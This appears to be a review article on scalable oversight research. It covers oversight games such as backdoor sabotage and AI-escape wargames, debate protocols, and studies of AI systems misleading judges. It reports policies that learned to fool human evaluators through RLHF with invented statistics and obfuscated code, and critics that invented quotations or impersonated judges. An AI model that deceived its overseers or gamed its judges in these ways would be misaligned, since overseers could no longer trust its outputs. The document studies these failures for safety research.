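In each game, a *Guard* tries to prevent something that a *Houdini* tries to get away with. Nearly every model played both roles against all the others. From the results, Engels and colleagues calculated two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in points into an expected result. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

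1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's. That chance falls to 24% when the Guard trails by 200 points, about 9% when it trails by 400, and 1% when it trails by 800.

The researchers also measured general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 400-point gap in their headline results is a gap in these ratings, so it does not by itself imply a 9% success rate. Its effect depends on how much each point of general rating improves performance in a particular game, and on which role is easier.

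The researchers assumed that a model's game rating stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. They first checked this on a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then answering each of the opponent's moves with the number that brings the two to 5. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed this pattern, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy.

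### Four games

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks one of two answers after two debaters have argued | Judges improve, debaters hardly do | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for sabotage in a program | Saboteurs improve much faster than reviewers | 10.0% |
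| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

The judge's 51.7% success rate in debate is barely above the 50% it would get by tossing a coin, so it has gained almost nothing from the debate, even though debate looks by far the safest of the games. The three low figures are close to the 9% that a 400-point deficit gives in plain Elo, but the method doesn't require this, since each game has its own slopes and starting points.

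In Debate and Wargames, the Houdini's line is nearly flat, so giving the same Guard a stronger opponent changes the result little, but replacing the Guard with a weaker one changes it a lot. This fits Wang's finding that the gap alone does not explain how fast a policy fools its judge.

### Going up in several steps

The success rates in the table assume that intermediate models can be used. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps narrows the gaps between models but creates more opportunities to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game and reported the success rate at that number.

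Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of game skill in both roles, that a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that the target is 800 points above the first Guard. Overseeing the target in a single step then succeeds 1% of the time. Two steps of 400 points both succeed (1/11)² of the time, or 0.8%, so adding an intermediate model slightly lowers the chance of success.

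If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, the Guard is still 400 points behind in a single step and wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead of its Houdini and wins 76% of the time, so the chance of winning all four is 0.76⁴, or 33%. The chain helps here because checking is easier than cheating when the two players are equally capable. In the researchers' calculations with equal slopes, extra steps never helped when the game favoured the Houdini.

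The calculation assumes that each win makes the stronger model trustworthy, but catching one sabotaged program doesn't make the model that wrote it safe to use as the next reviewer. It also multiplies the chances as if the steps were independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps might not be. A model that learns from the previous model's verdicts may also learn that model's blind spots. This probably happened to the small judges that Liu and colleagues trained on a larger judge's reasoning.

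Even a low failure rate becomes serious if developers have to repeat the procedure. Engels and colleagues describe a case in which a single failure means permanent loss of control. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance that developers are still in control falls to one half after about 69 repetitions.

### Does the extrapolation hold?

The experiments used 14 models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The widest gap was 274 points, and only 8 of the 91 possible pairs were more than 200 points apart. The estimates at 400 points therefore extend the fitted lines well beyond the data and assume that neither line flattens. If Guards stop improving first, long chains will do worse than estimated, and if Houdinis stop first, oversight will do better.

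Mafia gives a reason to distrust the straight lines. If the group eliminated a random player each day, the villagers would win 37.5% of games that start by day and about 47% of games that start at night, although Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win any of the games except Debate. The estimate of 13.5% is far below either figure. A skilled enemy may be able to mislead weak villagers so badly that they do worse than chance, but villagers who noticed this could go back to voting at random, which would give their win rate a floor that a fitted line lacks.

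It's also doubtful whether a Houdini's rating measures its ability to fool a verifier. Backdoor Code seems the most relevant game, since the Guard has to accept or reject finished work. The Houdini receives a correct program and has to add a flaw that makes it give a wrong output on one chosen input while still passing the ordinary tests. If it fails to produce a working back door in five attempts, it loses before the Guard has judged anything. Stronger models won more often because more of their back doors worked, but their working back doors were not clearly more likely to get past the Guard. The steep line for Houdinis therefore reflects programming skill.

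That appears to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss more of the errors that stronger models make. The kind of error may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues studied unintentional mistakes, whereas the back doors were deliberate changes to short programs, and many were obvious to humans.

In Wargames, the Guard plans actions instead of checking an answer. Each side lists five actions per simulated month, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the results and decides after five months whether the AI has escaped. A model's rating therefore depends on what Gemini judges plausible. Different models also used similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones escaped no more often.

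In all four games, the researchers only prompted the Houdinis and did not train them against the Guards, because many of the models were proprietary and training the whole range was not feasible. The fitted curves therefore describe provers that differ in ability but hardly search for the Guard's weaknesses. In earlier experiments, policies that did search learned to fool judges more capable than themselves, and the curves cannot predict when that would happen.

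A related trend appears when one model tries to talk another out of its safety rules. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that attack success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

### Checking answers that nobody optimised to deceive

An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the strong model and three weaker models as judges. It tested them on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, each question with two possible answers. In *consultancy*, the strong model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. In *debate*, two copies of the strong model argued for opposite answers. The judge also answered by itself.

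In one version of consultancy, the strong model, acting as consultant, could choose which answer to argue for. On questions without a source article or an image, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could score well just by agreeing. The judges came close to doing that, since they were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. If a developer used their verdicts as a reward, training would reinforce the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers.

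Debate made the judges better at noticing when the strong model had chosen wrongly, but somewhat less accurate when it had chosen correctly. Debate improved most on the judge answering alone when only the debaters could read a source article. On questions without an article, the weakest judge did worse after a debate than alone, and the other two weaker judges gained little or nothing.

These experiments varied the judges' ability, but the debaters did little to optimize their arguments to persuade them. At most, the debaters wrote four versions of each argument and used the one that Gemini Pro 1.5 rated most persuasive, which made no substantial difference to the judges' accuracy. The strong model's developers had also trained it to be honest, which may have made it poor at arguing for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues describe the results as a proxy for what would happen if developers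 trained the models on the judge's verdicts.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a verifier that gives no verdict. It reads another model's answer and measures how surprising each token is. If the verifier gives the T tokens of the answer probabilities p₁ to p_T, the surprise is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T)/T).

A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 has a perplexity of 10. High perplexity suggests that the answer is wrong. For example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned that date a low probability.

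Gorbett and Jana paired models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters and used AUC to measure how well the verifier's surprise at the answering model's output separated wrong answers from right ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the average AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's uncertainty about its own answer. AUC was almost unrelated to how much more accurate the verifier was than the answering model, with a rank correlation of 0.12. Verifiers of the same size as the answering model but from another family did as well as much stronger ones, probably because models with different training make different confident mistakes.

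The result was different on TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words. The correlation was 0.63, and the average AUC was 0.78 for pairs with a large gap and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A verifier that hasn't learned a fact has no basis for assigning a low probability to a wrong version of it. The researchers found no significant trend on grade-school mathematics.

Models of the same size can differ in skill in this study. In one of the best pairs on MMLU, both models had 7 billion parameters, but the verifier answered 72% of the questions correctly and the other model only 56%. In every pair, the verifier was at least about as accurate as the model it checked. The study therefore compares equally skilled verifiers with stronger ones and has no results for verifiers weaker than the model they check, the case that matters most for overseeing advanced AI.

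A high AUC would not establish soundness either, because a policy rewarded for keeping the verifier's surprise low would start to choose wrong answers that keep it low. On a multiple-choice question, it could give the wrong option that the verifier rates most likely. On an open question, it could repeat a popular misconception.

### People do not come in larger sizes

Developers can replace a small judge model with a larger one, but with human judges they can only choose more skilled evaluators, give them more time or better tools, or restrict what the prover may submit. Experiments on human verifiers are therefore useful even when the AI is well below human level in general ability, because they show early which human limits matter.

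Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether an ordinary training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at checking answers. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train a policy to score well on it. They used policies with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with gold labels. In one, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

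They tried two reward models for the reading task, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that imitated the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This was a reasonable stand-in because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

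Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Verdicts in error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
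| Reading, imitated verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, imitated preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Evaluators approved the trained policies' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the first reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing between two options.

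The faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, probably caused the increase in false positives. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for being correct, its accuracy improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. Harder questions don't explain the increase, because the false-positive rates compare the policies only on questions that both got wrong. Evaluators didn't put in less time after training either. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

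The trained policies had learned to make mistakes that people struggle to find. On the reading task, they invented statistics, quoted selectively from the passage, and stopped contradicting themselves. Their programs had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on running a few tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests.

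This experiment measures a false-positive rate on claims with known answers, as a test of soundness should, and shows that a policy can learn to fool people by practising on a substitute for them. But it isn't evidence about a wide capability gap, because people working without a time limit had produced the correct answers for the reading task. The evaluators were short of time, with three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The researchers did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so nobody knows how much of the increase in false positives would remain with more careful checking.

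*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. It beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

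The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. AI limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Under those limits, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number closely tracked how far opinions moved.

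A change of opinion on a contested policy is not an error, because there is no gold label for the right level of agreement. Someone who moves 13 points may have heard a good argument. The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, and AI raised far more than professional fundraisers did, but giving to a charity isn't a mistake either. The effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again 5 to 10 months later.

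Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. But nobody asked the participants to check the claims or paid them to find errors, as Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators. People trying to verify an argument might do better, though they would still face 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

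A developer could apply the same limits on speed and length to a prover that human experts check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the limits removed AI's advantage in changing opinions, but did not test whether slower, shorter messages help people reject a false claim.

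## Can a second strong model make up for a weak judge?

Debate is another way to help a weak judge. A second model, the *critic*, reads the prover's answer and tries to show that it is wrong. The critic is as capable as the prover, so it may notice a flaw that the judge would miss. The judge then has to settle only the point on which the two models disagree.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the more true and useful information.

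### Tracking down a false count

One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the prover claims there are 12 primes below 32, when there are 11. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but should not have to test all 32 numbers. The prover must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 12, so at least one is false, and the critic picks out a false one. The prover then has to split that half the same way.

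| Disputed range | True count | Prover's count | Prover's counts for the halves | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 11 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 5 | 6 | 3 and 3 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 26–27 |
| 26–27 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 27 |

The prover is now committed to claiming that 27 is prime. The judge divides 27 by 3 and rejects the original answer, after five additions and one test. If the prover had given the true count, it could have split every range truthfully, and the critic would have lost whichever ranges it challenged. For a count over 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the judge would need about 100 additions and still only one test.

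Like debate, sumcheck traces a false total down to a single claim. But its verifier picks the path at random, so it relies on polynomials to make the error detectable on almost every path. In debate the critic picks the path, so it can expose a false total even if only one entry is false.

Irving and colleagues showed that, if both models play optimally, the method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class that Shamir's theorem covers. The proof uses the fact that any such problem is equivalent to a game in which two players alternate moves and a fast program determines the winner from the finished sequence of moves. The models play the game, and the judge runs the program once.

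The proof still holds if that program consults an oracle, such as a lawyer, so debate avoids a limit on single provers, which can't prove some computations of this kind to a verifier that asks the oracle few questions. In the contract with one bad clause among 10,000, a critic that knows which clause is bad can name it, and the lawyer has to read only that clause.

### What the critic must be able to do

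With a second model as critic, the guarantee depends on the critic as well as the judge. Chen and colleagues list three assumptions behind debate: both models have the right incentives, they are equally able, and one of them is truthful. They are most concerned about the last, which rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and acknowledge that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting.

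In the prime-counting example, the critic has to know the true count for each half. A critic that could not count the primes among 2⁹⁹ numbers would not know which half to dispute, and the judge would be no better off than with no critic. So a claim that a judge is sound within a debate has to state how strong the critic is, as well as the limits on the prover.

The 2018 theorem also assumes that both models have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops this assumption. In its protocols, the model arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large change to a program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

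Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate on handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of an image, and two programs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the programs could only reveal real pixels, so the experiment did not test how a judge handles false evidence, such as a false statement about a contract.

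### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Refuting a false argument can be much harder than making one. Suppose a prover breaks an argument into 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false step. Even if the critic can determine that the conclusion is wrong, it has only a 1% chance of disputing the false step. The critic's failure gives the judge almost no evidence about whether the argument is correct, because a correct argument would have led to a similar debate.

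Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it had come up in experiments without anyone setting out to create it. They propose a protocol in which the second model, now called an *estimator*, gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to find the false step. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and claims it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. If the prover cannot find a bad estimate, the estimator wins.

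In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99% probability of being true. A prover that does not know which step is false has no grounds to challenge any of these estimates, since 99% is correct for a step chosen at random.

Some correct arguments fail too. Suppose all 100 steps are true, the conclusion needs every one of them, and the estimator again gives each a 99% chance of being true. The prover can show that any one of these figures is a percentage point too low, but together the hundred 1% doubts leave the conclusion uncertain. The protocol can't distinguish this argument from the flawed one, so it rejects both.

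Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee completeness only when the prover has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A program backed by many overlapping tests could satisfy this condition, but a contract that fails if any one clause is bad would not, unless the prover found another way to argue for it. Chen and colleagues require the computation to be robust, which excludes the same kind of contract.

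Soundness doesn't require stability. An honest estimator with about as much computation as a dishonest prover beats it on average. But the proof constructs the estimator for one prover whose strategy is already fixed, by repeatedly playing that prover against itself. For a stronger prover, the guarantee therefore requires a new estimator of similar strength and doesn't cover one from an earlier generation.

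These conditions are hard to get right even in theory. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. In *When Debate Fails*, Hannah Guan and Charles Hou trained language-model agents to follow the protocol on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

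### Training against a critic

A separate question is whether a critic can protect a judge from a policy trained against that judge. The best evidence so far is DeepMind's experiment of August 2026. Besides the version in which the policy learned to impersonate the judge, Kenton and colleagues ran one in which the policy was both prover and critic. It solved a mathematics problem, then attacked its own solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

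The same small, frozen judge read the solution and the critique. The prover's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured it, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy with gold labels as the reward.

On unseen problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with gold labels. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of gold labels. These figures come from three runs without a critic and four with a critic, but only one with gold labels. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

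A difference of two percentage points is small. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without gold labels would not know when to stop training.

They measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict matches the gold label and 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance. In a hypothetical example, a judge that accepts 70 of 75 correct solutions and 10 of 25 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58. If the prover learns to get 20 wrong solutions accepted instead of 10, the overall acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the MCC falls to 0.19. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily as the reward rose. The MCC stayed stable for much longer when a critic was used, and the prover stopped impersonating the judge.

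Part of this delay could come from the training setup. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the prover. After the same number of steps, the prover in the debate had therefore effectively practiced less against the judge. Running the version without a critic for longer at the lower rate would show how much of the delay this explains.

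Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy fooled this judge sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting the prover answer the critique slowed it further. With this extra turn, the policy's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the standard judge and one critique. The weakened judge's reliability started lower than the standard judge's but fell at a similar rate. The extra turn gave no advantage with the standard judge, which a single critique had already kept reliable.

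Other ways of helping the judge failed. When it compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the prover learned to fool it faster. When the prover had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly. Early debate runs with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did no better than training without a critic.

### Critics that exploit the judge

In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless the developer restricts them. Their 150-word limit prevented this, but it also left the critic little room to explain a subtle error.

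The critic got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it had no incentive to be fair. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the prover had misread the problem, and these tactics easily swayed the judge.

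Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in a similar debate on easier mathematics. The prover became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy, since the model could already solve most of the problems. They see the 768-token limit that Wells and colleagues set on its reasoning as a way of weakening it artificially.

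The prover's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training needs only a difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a hostile critic leads the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge would be useless for deciding which solutions to release, but the prover would still earn the most reward by solving the problem. In one DeepMind run with the weakened judge, the prompts told both players to mislead. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it, but the prover's accuracy rose about as high as in debates with ordinary prompts.

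Such a critic mainly harms completeness, since it gets correct answers rejected. That may be acceptable in training, but it is a serious problem if people rely on the verdicts. Even in training, a critic that could get every solution rejected would leave the prover with nothing to learn from.

### When a critique helps

A second strong model helps only if it knows something the judge does not and the judge uses that knowledge well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied these conditions without training any model. The prover wrote a program or solved an abstract puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and the critic, another copy of the prover's model, could agree or disagree with the answer. In a comparison condition, the judge read the prover's defence of its answer without hearing from a critic.

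The table gives the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights its performance on correct and wrong answers equally. Some scores come from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the same experiments.

| Strong model and judge | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Judge reads answer only | With prover's defence | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
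| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B and 35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss, 120B and 20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

The critic clearly helped the first three judges and made no difference to the last two. The result depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last two pairs it was not, or only by a negligible margin. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the result, because it was larger for the last pair than for the two bigger Qwen3.5 models. Where the critic helped, the judge's false-positive rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with the prover's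 defence alone, and the judge rejected hardly any more correct answers.

The last two judges also mostly stopped checking. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarised what the critic had written. The first three judges kept checking nearly every time, but they may still have relied on the critic. In the later account, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics are wrong more often on hard questions, which may explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely rubber-stamping the critic's view.

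They also added mathematics problems. In one result, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it read only the answer, 0.68 with the prover's defence, and 0.75 after a full debate. The debate improved on the defence but not on the answer alone, so the critic had only undone the harm of letting the prover argue its case.

One critique was usually enough. Where the critic helped, further rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts. This agrees with the DeepMind result for the standard judge. But neither experiment tested disputes that take many steps to resolve, which the theory of debate is meant to handle.

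In 2026 Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate training, tested a method between prompting and training. They sampled 50 solutions per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each player made several attempts and submitted the one that a weaker open model scored highest. As the prover's number of attempts rose from 1 to 20, its accuracy fell on programming questions and rose by about 20 percentage points on puzzles. Adding a critic limited the damage on programming and on formal proofs in Lean. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on Lean.

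Letting the critic choose its best attempt added no measurable accuracy. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that a frozen critic was no better than none. Both results could be right, because a frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a single frozen verifier. This combined verifier may be better than the judge alone and withstand 20 attempts per question, yet still have blind spots that a long training run would expose. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that selecting among samples cannot teach a prover a trick that works on every question. The main experiment had only 28 questions, so a small benefit from a better critic would have been easy to miss.

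### How wide a gap has debate covered?

The DeepMind judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own, and the policy trained with a critic peaked near 75%. Debate therefore kept a judge useful across a modest gap of about nine percentage points, between two models from the same developer with similar designs and training data. The judge also sometimes had to solve the problem itself, because it was instructed to assess the final answer and not the reasoning. When the critic exposed a flawed step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right anyway, which a debate should in theory make unnecessary.

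The widest gap in Elasky and colleagues' experiments was much larger. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, but it scored 0.906 when judging answers from a model that solved 62.5%. Checking a proposed rule against a puzzle's examples is far easier than discovering the rule. But nobody had trained the prover or the critic to persuade that judge, so this experiment had almost no optimisation pressure, whereas the earlier one had heavy pressure but a small gap.

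### Does debate remove the judge's blind spots?

A frozen judge keeps its blind spots during a debate, but debate can stop the prover from exploiting them if the critic can point out the trick and the judge understands the objection. This is probably why impersonation disappeared from the DeepMind debates, since a critic can easily show in 50 words that the prover is only pretending to be the judge.

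However, the critic has the same access to the judge and can look for flaws in the judge that make it reject good answers. Long replies, capital letters and invented quotations have each persuaded at least one judge. Debate is safe only if the judge accepts some true objection to every tempting wrong answer and rejects false objections to correct ones. A stronger pair of debaters will test the judge harder on both.

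A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the first condition may already be hard to meet. They used gold labels to train a critic against a frozen prover. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. A more capable critic wouldn't solve either problem.

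When one model plays both prover and critic, it will probably miss as critic any mistake that it cannot recognise as prover. Irving and colleagues took encouragement from Go, where programs become superhuman by training against themselves with only the rules of the game as judge. KataGo trained this way and still lost to the ring attack, even though its judge could not be fooled. Its training opponent was a copy of itself, which had the same weakness and so never exploited it.
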